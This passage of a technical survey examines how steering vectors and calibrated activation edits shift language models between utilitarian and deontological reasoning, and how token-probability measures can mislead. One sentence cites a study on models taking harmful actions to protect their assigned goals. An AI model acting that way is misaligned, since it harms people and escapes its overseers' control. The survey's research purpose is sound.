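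Random vectors can also shift answers toward one moral framework. Xu and Sun's random vector, scaled to the length of the framework vectors, lowered the utilitarian score and left the Kantian score unchanged. This moved answers toward Kant about a tenth as much as an instruction does. A researcher who compared a Kantian vector only with unsteered answers would have attributed this shift to the vector's Kantian direction.

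Quality checks show whether the model can still answer properly. In Xu and Sun's study, a useful vector had to raise the target score by at least 1/12 and beat random vectors by at least 1/24. It could lower coherence and factual accuracy by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raise refusals by no more than two percentage points. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post, also recommends short versions of standard ability tests and a check on perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to good text. To show that a vector represents the framework it is named after, researchers also need to compare it with the vector for the opposing theory, because none of these controls tests this.

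### Why the same vector helps one answer and hurts another

An average shift can hide large differences between questions. If steering moves three answers by +2, +2 and −1, the average is +1, although one answer has moved the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The average effect was positive, but steering made the desired answer less likely relative to its opposite on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets.

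The training pairs partly predicted which vectors would fail. For each pair, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine between its activation difference and the average difference over all pairs. When the individual differences pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and fewer answers moved the wrong way. When they were scattered, the average described few of the pairs well. If the effect grows in proportion to the dose, a larger dose will push the answers that move the wrong way further in that direction.

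Braun and colleagues also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Some pairs of these vectors were almost perpendicular, with cosines as low as 0.07, yet all seven types worked about equally well on average. A vector can therefore steer a behaviour without being the model's only direction for it. The 36 datasets consist of questions with two possible answers, so the figures may differ for moral arguments written out in full.

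### Adjusting the strength to the prompt

Adding a fixed steering vector shifts every prompt's activations by the same amount, however closely they already match the target. *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) proposed SARA, which instead rescales the activations according to their similarity to two reference prompts. One states that only moral duties matter, and the other that only consequences do. Kantian steering moves the activations toward the first prompt and away from the second, and utilitarian steering does the reverse.

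The method records the activations for the dilemma and for both reference prompts. Because the prompts differ in length, it reduces each set to the same number of components by singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity of the dilemma's activations to each reference, s_target and s_avoid, and multiplies the original activations by

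1 + s_target − s_avoid

With similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the factor is 1.2. Multiplication can strengthen or weaken existing activations, but it leaves zeros unchanged. The sign of each component in the decomposition is also arbitrary, as it is for principal directions, so the similarities can depend on which sign the software returns.

Tlaie tested SARA on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, with one dilemma about whether to report a parent who has committed a crime. Tlaie steered the model at each of its 18 layers, collected five answers per layer, and had two larger language models classify the answers by ethical school. Utilitarian steering produced more answers classed as utilitarian, and Kantian steering produced more classed under duties and other prior values. Both effects were stronger than with activation addition, and fewer answers moved toward non-target schools.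 In an example from layer 14, steering changed the model's reasons but not its advice to report the parent.

Early and late layers worked best in this experiment, while the middle third gave mixed results. Shi's Fisher ratio, however, peaked about a third of the way up a different model, so layer choices evidently don't carry over from one method and model to another. The evidence for SARA also comes from only one dilemma and one small model. Xu and Sun point out that, because each answer received a single label, the test could not detect an answer that became both more Kantian and more utilitarian.

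A more recent method keeps the fixed direction and varies only its strength. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) analyses how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by editing its weights. It shows that the edit amounts to adding a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Training the model component that sets this strength improved the results further. The edit was meant to stop the model from repeating itself, which is much easier to verify than whether a model follows a moral framework.

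### A larger dose may not mean more of the same

Treating the dose as an amount of Kantian reasoning assumes that a direction keeps its meaning at every norm. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample. Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four norms, and toward only that task. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well toward a different task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

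This is possible because later layers respond nonlinearly. Suppose one feed-forward unit adds arguments from duty when the amount of v in the residual stream exceeds 1, and another cancels those arguments and adds arguments from welfare when the amount exceeds 2. A dose of 1.5 would then make the answer more Kantian, while a dose of 3 in the same direction would make it more utilitarian.

Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors whose effect changes with their length, so a mean difference between two sets of prompts might behave more regularly. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a defensible definition of a natural steering vector, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than mean differences. His result shows that a vector's effect can change with its length, but not how often this happens with ordinary steering vectors.

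There is little evidence either way for moral frameworks. Shi found a steady increase up to a coefficient of 60, but only in the balance between a few answer words. Xu and Sun planned to test whether the framework-specific share of the effect stays the same when the dose doubles, but could not because the total change in the scores was too small in 14 of 15 cases. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla examined steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model and found that the sparse-autoencoder features that made up a vector almost never included the features for the concept it was named after. The autoencoder may have represented some of those concepts poorly, but the result is also a reason to doubt that a vector's length measures how much of its concept is added.

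A researcher therefore has to read the answers at each dose rather than extrapolate from one dose to the next. For example, 70% of the full dose won't necessarily make a model reason 70% like a Kantian.

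## Measuring the shift through next-token probabilities

Reading every steered answer is slow, and two readers may disagree about how Kantian an argument is. Yuan and colleagues avoid both problems by having the model name its moral framework at a known place in the answer. Just before the model writes the name, they measure the probability it assigns to each of the two frameworks' names.

### Reading the probabilities after "From a"

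The prompt contains a summary of a conflict from Reddit and asks for a verdict on the narrator's behaviour, then a one-sentence reason. The reason must start with "From a", followed by the name of a framework and the word "perspective". After "From a", the next token should therefore begin one of the two names. If p_uti is the probability of the first token of "utilitarianism" and p_deo that of the first token of "deontology", the utilitarian token share is

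U_op = p_uti / (p_uti + p_deo)

The share is 0.75 whether the two names have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 or 0.0003 and 0.0001. In the second case, 99.96% of the probability belongs to other tokens, so the model will almost certainly write neither name. Strong steering can cause this, so researchers should report the sum p_uti + p_deo along with the share. Yuan and colleagues report a related figure, the proportion of answers that broke the required format. When they blocked the deontological pathway, it was 1.4% in Llama-2-7B-Chat but 15.2% in Yi-1.5-6B-Chat, the smallest of their three models. In Vicuna-7B, two alternative ways of computing the steering directions produced no usable answers when the target was pure deontology.

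A first token can also be ambiguous. If the tokenizer splits "deontology" into pieces and the first piece is only "de", p_deo includes the probability of every other word that starts with that token. The prompt makes such words unlikely, but a steered model may no longer follow it.

The model gives its verdict before it names a framework, so the share also depends on the verdict. Suppose a model names utilitarianism with probability 0.8 after "acceptable" and 0.4 after "unacceptable". If it accepts half of the acts, its average share is 0.6. If steering makes it accept three quarters of them, the average rises to 0.7, even though its choice of framework after each verdict hasn't changed. Comparing the shares separately for each verdict would reveal this. The written reason also cannot have led to the verdict, because it comes afterward, and the model may name whichever framework best fits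 the verdict.

### From one dilemma to a score

Yuan and colleagues average the share over 495 dilemmas and add several companion measures. One is the naming rate, U_ip, which is the proportion of complete answers following the format that mention only utilitarianism. For each of the three models, it differed from the mean share by only about one percentage point on average. This agreement does not independently support the share, because the model generates the name from the same probabilities.

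The other measures compare the share with a target, such as 70% utilitarian. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the target and the mean share, over eleven targets from 0% to 100%. The rank correlation is 1 if higher targets always produce higher shares. The monotonicity violation rate is the proportion of times the share falls when the target is raised to the next level. The last two are calculated for each dilemma and then averaged.

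A model can do well on the last two measures and still miss its targets badly. If the shares at the eleven targets were 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, the rank correlation would be 1 and there would be no violations. But the model would never lean utilitarian, and its mean absolute error would be 45 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama-2 when they put the target weights in the prompt instead of steering. The rank correlation was 0.93 and there were no violations, but the mean absolute error was 15 points. The mean utilitarian share rose sharply, from about 10% at a target of 40% to 76% at a target of 60%.

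The error measure is also limited because it uses the mean share over all dilemmas. If the target is 50%, a model that splits its probability evenly between the two frameworks on every dilemma has an error of zero, but so does a model that puts all its probability on utilitarianism for half the dilemmas and on deontology for the rest. Only the first model would suit someone who wants an assistant to balance the frameworks in each answer.

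### Why log-odds show shifts that the share hides

The share is easier to relate to steering after a change of scale. Dividing it by one minus the share gives the odds of utilitarianism against deontology. The denominator of the softmax cancels, so the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two tokens' logits:

log(U_op / (1 − U_op)) = log(p_uti / p_deo) = z_uti − z_deo

A share of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 and a logit difference of about 1.1. If steering adds 2 to the difference, it multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The resulting change in the share depends on its starting value.

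| Share before | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Share after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −3.9 | −1.9 | 0.13 | +0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 0.98 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.997 | +0.02 |

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to use this scale. It shows that, in a simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. M is a fixed number for each token that depends on the steering vector. The logit difference between two tokens therefore changes in proportion to α, while the share follows an S-shaped curve.

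Shi uses logit differences because her models are often nearly certain. In 59% of her benchmark questions, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1, so even a substantial shift in the log-odds would barely change it. Before taking logarithms, she adds up the probabilities of four tokens on each side: "acceptable" and "yes" against "unacceptable" and "no", each with and without a capital letter. Newer models can be even more certain about the first token of an answer. On school mathematics problems, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. Adding 2 to the log-odds would raise that by less than half a percentage point.

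A large shift in logits can also be unimportant in practice. Raising the utilitarian share from 0.0001 to 0.0007 adds about 2 to the log-odds, but a user would still almost never see a utilitarian answer. The logit difference is the better measure of how strongly the vector steered the model, while the share shows how often the answer would change.

### What the measure saves

Estimating the share by sampling takes many answers. If the true value is 0.75, 100 sampled answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.04, while the token probabilities give the exact value from a single position. This makes it practical to compare many layers and doses, and to detect effects too small to change any answer. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same approach for moral ratings from 0 to 5. Reading the logits of the digits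 almost eliminated unparseable answers and removed the need to repeat questions.

Measuring the share also doesn't require a model or person to rate the answers. Yuan and colleagues criticize earlier steering work in which a language model rated free-form answers on a seven-point scale and only 21 answers were checked by hand. They add that even human annotators find it hard to say how utilitarian a text is.

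In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied the same formula to pairs of opposing answers about seven other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across steering settings, gains on the tuning questions and gains on new questions had a rank correlation of 0.945. This suggests the measure is repeatable, but doesn't establish that it tracks moral reasoning.

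### The direct route from vector to token

A steering vector can raise the utilitarian token share without changing how the model reasons about the dilemma. If a researcher adds αv after the last layer, and we again ignore the final rescaling, the logit difference changes by

α (w_uti − w_deo) · v

where w_uti and w_deo are the output-matrix columns for the two tokens. With a dot product of 0.5 and α = 4, the difference grows by 2, which turns an even split into a share of 0.88. No layers remain that could have used the vector to weigh anyone's welfare. The sentence that follows may still sound utilitarian, because the model continues from the name it has just written. A researcher could get the same effect by typing "utilitarianism" into the answer.

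A steering vector added at an earlier layer can also affect the logits directly, because part of it can remain in the residual stream until they are computed, as *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) explains. This is a particular concern with the method of Yuan and colleagues, who use the first tokens of the two names both to select feed-forward units and to measure success.

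In one experiment, they asked Llama-2 to choose between A, never violating rights or duties, and B, maximizing welfare even if this sometimes violates a right. The steered model chose B in 35% of its answers when the target was 40% utilitarian, and in 88% when the target was 80%. This is some evidence that steering did more than boost the names of the theories, since the question named neither. But A always stood for deontology, so a vector that happened to favour the letter B would have produced the same result.

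Steering can act on the answer letters rather than on what they stand for. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with A, B and C always standing for the same three labels. They then reassigned the letters and steered with the same vectors. The effect mostly stayed with the old letters, whereas it should have moved to the new ones if the vectors represented the labels. Under one reassignment, the score for the old target letter rose by 3.0 relative to its alternative, while the score for the correct label fell by 0.3. The problem depends on the task, because on Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms, the effect followed the meaning.

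Researchers can use the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix, to see which tokens the vector directly makes more likely. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) applied it to vectors that make a model backtrack in its reasoning. A vector from layer 10 worked even though it did not directly make words associated with backtracking more likely. Vectors from later layers did, but steered less well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) instead found that a concept was easier to steer when its direction, multiplied by the output matrix, gave more weight to its token, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts in five models. Directly raising token probabilities may therefore explain some steering effects but not others.

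A stricter check is to steer with the difference between the two names' output columns, scaled to the same length as the real vector. If this raises the share just as much, the share is no evidence that the real vector does more than favour a name. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes this control for vectors that switch a model from one software tool to another. In two small models, those vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.24 with the difference between the tool names' columns, compared with 0.01 for random directions.

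A low cosine does not rule out the direct route. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters. Changing the words would also help, for instance by measuring the probabilities of "duty" and "welfare" after a different opening phrase.

### When both frameworks rise together

When one framework's share rises, the other's must fall, even if both probabilities rise. Suppose a vector raises p_uti from 0.10 to 0.30 and p_deo from 0.10 to 0.60. The utilitarian share falls from 0.50 to 0.33, even though the model is three times as likely to name utilitarianism. The sum of the two probabilities rises from 0.20 to 0.90, which shows that the vector mainly made the model more likely to name one of the two frameworks.

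The same problem arises with reasons. Anna could refuse to lie both because she would be using Tom's trust and because he would waste his evening. An answer that improves both arguments is more Kantian and more utilitarian, but the two frameworks' shares cannot both rise. Xu and Sun therefore score each framework separately, and they found that their vectors for opposing theories moved both scores in much the same way. If they had recorded only a share, a vector that raised both scores equally would have seemed to have no effect.

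A share of 0.5 is just as hard to interpret, because the model may be unsure which name to write or may be about to use both theories. Yuan and colleagues ask for the main framework and discard answers that analyse both, so the naming rate excludes those answers.

### Answers that change framework along the way

Longer answers often switch moral frameworks partway through. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* examined about 3,600 answers from GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In each answer, the model went through four steps: it identified the moral issue, considered intentions and context, looked at the case from several perspectives, and reached a judgment. The instructions avoided words such as "duties" and "consequences". Another language model then divided 100 points among five moral theories at each step, and the theory with the most points counted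 as dominant.

The dominant theory changed in 55% to 58% of moves between consecutive steps, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same one throughout. If each step's dominant theory were chosen independently at random from the five, it would change in 80% of moves and stay the same throughout in 0.8% of answers. The models were more consistent than chance, but a measurement at one step would misrepresent most of their answers. For example, GPT-5 on average leaned most toward deontology at the first, second and fourth steps, and toward utilitarianism at the third.

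Some of this drift may be small. The leading theory at each step averaged only 24 to 29 points, and an even split would give each theory 20, so a small change in scores can count as a switch. The third step's request for several perspectives may also have encouraged models to weigh costs and benefits. But human annotators judged 94% of the sampled switches logically justified, so the switches were usually more than random noise.

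Yuan and colleagues' reasons are only one sentence long, which leaves less room for drift and makes a single token a more suitable measure there. But requiring one framework may change the answer. In a related experiment in the trajectories study, six OpenAI models reasoned step by step about 100 scenarios. They matched the benchmark's answers 60.8% of the time when free to combine theories and 53.4% when told to use only one. The single framework a steered model names may therefore be a poor guide to how it would argue if it were free to combine several.

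### Whether the text follows the token

Researchers used first-token probabilities for multiple-choice tests and opinion surveys long before applying them to moral steering. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether these probabilities match what models write. They gave six chat models 414 survey questions, shuffled the options ten times, and compared the most probable option letter at the first token with the option chosen in the full answer. The two disagreed in up to 66% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Yuan and colleagues steered, and in as few as 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

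Refusals explained part of the gap between first-token probabilities and written answers, since a model can give "B" a higher probability than the other letters and then decline to answer. A conversational opening such as "Sure" also pushes the choice to a later token. When the example in the prompt ended with "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter model's first-token probabilities favoured C in about 85% of cases, although its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up on rewording and reordering questions, found written answers more stable than first tokens, except in one model where the two already agreed.

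These mismatch rates do not transfer directly to Yuan and colleagues' measure, which skips the start of the answer and reads the token after a fixed phrase. But such a phrase does not solve every problem. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models predict people's answers to political surveys, producing 32 million simulated responses. Reading the probabilities after "My answer is" helped on some surveys and hurt on another. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answers read this way often changed when the options were reordered or relabelled. Their agreement score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.24 with the phrase and 0.23 without it, compared with 0.54 for writing a free answer and then classifying it.

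Newer work shows that the token and the text agree well when the format makes the token's meaning clear. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models to questions about moral vignettes in six languages. They interpreted many of the replies twice, once by the opening "yes" or "no" and once by the whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", but in 31.3% of replies to questions phrased like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The models had usually kept the same judgment, but a "yes" to the negative question could mean either that the act was wrong or that it wasn't. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested answer tokens that committed the model to an action, and found that the model then called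 the matching tool in nearly every response.

By this standard, the token after "From a" is a good measure of which framework the model will name. It is weaker evidence of the reasons that follow, which human annotators found usually, but not always, matched the named framework. Next-token probabilities can be a much weaker guide to longer answers. When Xu and Sun copied the internal states of the last prompt token from an instructed run, the next-token probabilities matched that run's exactly, but the full answers lacked most of the instruction's effect.

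Evidence from steering other behaviours is mixed on whether these measures match what a model writes in free text. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) relied mainly on multiple-choice scores because previous studies had found that they generally correlate with behaviour in free text. Im and Li's mean vectors did best on most behaviours under both kinds of measurement. But a measure can rank methods correctly and still overstate or understate how much steering changes an answer. Raj found that gains in answer probability carried over unevenly to free text in tests of sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Gao and colleagues had three language models judge 918 free-text answers, and the judgements sometimes supported a different conclusion from the multiple-choice scores.

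### Choosing between a token and a full-answer score

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the wordings that express a choice, so the result doesn't depend on one word, then averages over several ways of asking the question. This works well for a choice between two actions, where most wordings are short. A Kantian argument has far too many possible wordings to list, so a researcher would have to sample answers and have a judge classify them.

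Xu and Sun's rubric gives points for applying a framework to the situation and none for naming it, so making the word "deontology" more likely would not raise the score by itself. A rubric can also give credit for both theories in one answer. But the scores depend on the judge, whose preferences and mistakes can look like an effect of steering, so Xu and Sun had a model from another family re-score some of the answers. Their scale has only six steps per answer, so it can miss small shifts that token probabilities would detect.

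The token share is useful for searches over many layers and doses, and for applications where the framework's name itself matters, such as a simulation in which each model must declare a position. For those uses, researchers should report it with the summed probability and the logit difference. A claim that steering changed the model's moral reasoning requires scores for both frameworks on complete answers. Researchers can use the share to narrow hundreds of settings down to a few, then use a rubric to test those few on dilemmas not used in the search.

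## Steering to a chosen mix of the two frameworks

The coefficient in the ordinary steering equation has no natural minimum or maximum, so a user can't tell in advance which value will make a model 70% utilitarian or make its text incoherent. Yuan and colleagues wanted a control with a fixed scale. If a user asks for 70% utilitarianism and 30% deontology, the model's utilitarian token share should be about 0.7.

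The method has two stages. The first blocks part of the computation that feeds the unwanted framework, which works like a switch. The second uses answers from the blocked models to find two directions in the residual stream, then adjusts the stream until its projections onto those directions match the weights requested for the two frameworks.

### Finding and blocking a pathway

Yuan and colleagues call the first stage Convergent-Divergent Routing. They began by training a linear probe on each attention head's output at the last prompt token, using 18,200 deontology items and 13,700 utilitarian items from the ETHICS benchmark. A head counted as relevant to a framework if the rank correlation between its probe's predictions and the labels exceeded a threshold, which was 0.40 for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

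Of that model's 1,024 heads, 228 passed for both frameworks. They span layers 7 to 31 and are most common in the middle layers. In layer 15, 23 of the 32 heads passed for both. Because the labels measure acceptability for one framework and pleasantness for the other, a head that predicts both may encode something general, such as whether a situation is good or bad.

The next step sorts the feed-forward units. In these models, unit r has the activation

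m_r = φ(x · g_r) (x · w_r)

where x is the input from the residual stream, g_r and w_r are the unit's two input vectors, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The unit multiplies its output vector by m_r and adds the result to the stream. To decide which units belong to deontology, the method takes the dot product of each w_r with the output-matrix column for the first token of "deontology". In Llama-2, a unit belongs to the framework if its product is at least half a standard deviation above the layer's average. The same procedure with "utilitarianism" gives the utilitarian units.

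This scoring comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to output vectors. There, the dot product shows how much an active unit directly raises or lowers a token's logit. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of sampled output vectors from GPT-2 and matched 37% of these tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Yuan and colleagues instead score an input vector, which shows how a unit responds when the stream already points toward the name. The unit's output could promote the name, suppress it or be unrelated to it.

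The threshold also largely determines how many units the method finds. The method assigned about 30.6% of Llama-2's units to utilitarianism and 30.3% to deontology. In a normal distribution, 30.9% of values lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean, so noise would have produced nearly the same figures. About 10% of the units are in both sets, close to the 9% expected if two sets of this size were chosen independently at random. The method might therefore find just as much divergence between two names unrelated to ethics.

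A layer counts as a branch point if it has at least one shared head and the overlap between the two sets of units is below a threshold. Overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Yuan and colleagues set the threshold to 1, so any two sets that aren't identical pass. In Llama-2, 25 of the 32 layers count as branch points, which is a broad intervention for a method meant to be localized.

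The program blocks the shared heads' contribution only for units that belong solely to the framework it is steering away from. If the target is utilitarianism, the program computes at each branch point what the input x would have been if the shared heads in that layer had contributed nothing. Units that belong only to deontology use this reduced input, and all other units use the normal one. The deontological units keep working and still receive what the other heads and the earlier layers have written. About a fifth of the units in each Llama-2 layer belong only to deontology.

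The table gives the mean utilitarian token share over the 495 test dilemmas.

| Model | Unsteered | Deontological units blocked | Utilitarian units blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |

In Llama-2 and Yi, blocking moved the share of utilitarian answers in the intended direction both times. In Vicuna, it lowered the share both times, so switching the model to utilitarianism produced fewer utilitarian answers than leaving it alone. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response and connect it with how poorly the two frameworks separate in Vicuna.

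Another possibility is that blocking pushes the model toward deontology regardless of which units are blocked, much as random vectors moved answers toward Kant in Xu and Sun's models. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen units would have measured this effect, but the published experiments do not include that test. An effect that was the same in both of Vicuna's settings would not explain the 46-point gap that remains between them.

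### Two directions from a method for brain signals

Blocking offers only two settings. To find directions for the settings in between, Yuan and colleagues averaged the residual stream over each answer. They then used Common Spatial Patterns, a technique from research on brain-computer interfaces, to compare the two kinds of blocking.

*Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis* (Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues, 2008) used the technique to tell from scalp electrodes which movement a person was imagining. Imagining a left-hand movement weakens a rhythm over the right motor cortex, and imagining a right-hand movement weakens it over the left. The two conditions therefore differ in how strongly the signal fluctuates at each electrode. The technique searches for a weighted sum of the electrode signals that fluctuates a lot in one condition and very little in the other.

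For the language model, let S_U be the covariance matrix of the activations from utilitarian answers and S_D the one from deontological answers. The variance of the utilitarian activations along a direction w is wᵀS_U w. The method looks for the direction that maximizes the ratio

wᵀS_U w / wᵀS_D w

Setting its derivative to zero gives the generalized eigenvalue problem

S_U w = λ S_D w

The solutions are the directions w for which multiplying by either matrix gives the same vector, up to a factor λ. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that λ is the variance ratio. The solution with the largest λ becomes the utilitarian direction u, and the one with the smallest λ becomes the deontological direction d, both scaled to length 1.

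Suppose, for example, that each activation consists of two numbers, which are uncorrelated in both groups. The utilitarian activations have variances of 4 and 1 along the two axes, and the deontological ones have variances of 1 and 2. The ratio of utilitarian to deontological variance is 4 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so u is (1, 0) and d is (0, 1).

The method subtracts each group's average before computing the covariances, so the averages don't affect the result. This doesn't matter for brain signals, because filtering has already removed their average. It does matter for steering, which pushes the activations toward one end of a direction. If utilitarian answers have projections of −3 and 3 onto u and deontological answers have −1 and 1, the variance ratio is 9, but both groups average 0, so neither end of u is the utilitarian end. In layer 17 of Llama-2, the two groups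 separated clearly when Yuan and colleagues projected them onto u and d, so their averages probably differ there, though the method doesn't guarantee it.

The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, as it is for principal directions. Blankertz and colleagues could ignore this because their classifier uses the power of the projected signal, which is the same for w and −w. The steering method uses the projection itself, so it needs a rule for choosing the sign, but the steering paper doesn't give one.

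There is also an inconsistency in the printed solution. Yuan and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of S_D and factor the result as LLᵀ, where L is a lower triangular matrix. Substituting v = Lᵀw then turns the problem into an ordinary eigenvalue problem:

L⁻¹ S_U L⁻ᵀ v = λv, with w = L⁻ᵀv

The paper instead gives L⁻ᵀ S_U L⁻¹ and w = L⁻¹v, which would be correct for the factorization LᵀL. Some numerical software uses that convention, so this may only be a misprint. With LLᵀ, the printed formulas would generally give directions that do not maximize the ratio. Anyone reproducing the method should check the transposes and signs in the released code.

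### Solving for the smallest edit

Dual Logit Calibration, the last step, computes how far to move the stream. At a branch-point layer, the residual stream h has a projection onto each direction. The method multiplies both by a constant k and treats them as if they were logits:

s_U = k(u · h) and s_D = k(d · h)

Let α_U and α_D be the requested weights, which sum to 1. The softmax of s_U and s_D equals these weights exactly when s_D − s_U = log(α_D/α_U). Writing a for d − u, the edited stream therefore has to satisfy

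k a · (h + Δh) = log(α_D/α_U)

Many edits Δh would do this. The shortest one lies along a, because any part of the edit perpendicular to a adds length without changing the left side. Its size follows directly:

Δh = [(1/k) log(α_D/α_U) − a · h] a / ‖a‖²

Suppose that k = 1, ‖a‖² = 2 and a · h = 0.5, and the user wants 70% utilitarianism. Then log(0.3/0.7) is −0.847. Subtracting 0.5 gives −1.347, and dividing by 2 gives −0.674, so the edit is −0.674a. This raises utilitarianism's weight in the softmax of the two projections from 38% to 70%. ‖a‖² equals 2 only if u and d are perpendicular, as they are in the two-number example. Common Spatial Patterns does not generally produce perpendicular directions.

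The same example shows what a wrong sign would do. With u = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), the numbers above fit a stream of (1, 1.5), and the edit moves it to about (1.67, 0.83). If the software had returned u as (−1, 0), a would be (1, 1), and the edit would move the stream to about (−0.67, −0.17). The calculated weights would still be exactly 70% and 30%, but the stream's first number would fall instead of rising.

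The formula is equivalent to removing the component of h along a, then adding a fixed multiple of a that depends only on the requested weights. Every token of every dilemma therefore leaves the layer with the same value along a, and any information the model had stored along that direction is lost. An ordinary steering vector preserves the differences between dilemmas because it adds the same amount to each. At a target of 50%, the logarithm is zero, so the edit only removes the component.

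At targets of 0% and 100% the logarithm is infinite, so Yuan and colleagues add a small constant ε to both weights. They do not give its value, although it determines how strongly the method steers at these two targets. A target of 90% requires a gap of 2.2 between the two projections. At 100% the gap would be 6.9 with an ε of 0.001 and 13.8 with an ε of one millionth.

The edit sets two projections at one layer, but it doesn't directly set the output probabilities. Later layers process the edited stream nonlinearly, and the next branch point then edits it again. Nothing in the derivation implies that a gap of 0.847 at layer 17 should produce a utilitarian token share of 70%. Nor does the derivation justify setting k to 1, as Yuan and colleagues did in all three models, rather than to 0.5 or 3. Whether the share follows the target therefore has to be tested experimentally.

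### How close the shares came to their targets

In Llama-2, the mean share stayed close to the target. Over eleven targets from 0% to 100%, the published deviations average 2.2 percentage points, and the largest is 4.8. For example, targets of 40% and 60% produced mean shares of 41% and 62%.

For Yi, the average error was 8.6 points. The share was 17% at a target of 30% and 70% at a target of 50%, so most of the change occurred between those two targets. At a target of 100%, the share reached only 86%, slightly less than with blocking alone.

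Vicuna's average error was 4.7 points, but this required an extra step because the ordinary method failed to distinguish targets above 50% from those below. Yuan and colleagues first blocked the deontological units for targets above 50% and the utilitarian units for all others, then applied the calibrated edit on top. They leave explaining why Vicuna needs this step to future work.

The table compares the average errors, in percentage points, with those of three simpler methods. The two simpler activation methods use the same calibration formula.

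| Method | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stated in the prompt | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Edits to the most predictive attention heads | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Edits at the best single layer, with directions from prompts | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Full method | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The advantage in Llama-2 is large. The Vicuna comparison is less fair, because the paper does not describe applying the extra blocking step to the other methods.

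Prompting also did better than its average suggests, because it was almost perfect at the two extremes, with mean shares of 99.97% and 0.00% in Llama-2 and 99.91% and 0.00% in Vicuna. On this measure, someone who wants purely utilitarian or purely deontological answers therefore gains nothing from steering. Prompting failed at the targets in between, but the prompt's wording may have contributed. The two weights were followed by the instruction "Break close cases in favor of the higher-weight framework". A model that follows this instruction will switch abruptly near 50%, as Llama-2 did. Nobody here tested an instruction to choose utilitarianism with a probability of 60%, which might have worked better or worse.

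Yuan and colleagues also repeated the Llama-2 experiment with other data. With directions from a second set of 14,167 Reddit posts, the average error was 3.3 points. On DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday conflicts, they used 1,160 dilemmas to find the directions and 200 for testing, and the error was 6.1 points. When they replaced deontology with justice, it was 7.9 points. Higher targets still gave higher shares in all three tests, but in the last two the share fell sharply between targets of 50% and 40%, from 54% to 23% on DailyDilemmas and from 62% to 23% for utilitarianism against justice.

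### Why a mean of 60% may hide two kinds of answer

All these errors use the mean share over the whole test set. A mean of 60% can therefore come from a model that has a 60% chance of naming utilitarianism on each dilemma, or from one that always names it on three out of five dilemmas and never on the others.

The results show signs of such a split. At a target of 20%, the mean share of utilitarian answers was 17% in Llama-2 and 16% in Vicuna, but the medians were near zero. At least half of the dilemmas therefore had almost no chance of a utilitarian answer, and the mean came mostly from the rest. Yuan and colleagues report that many shares were near 100% at high targets.

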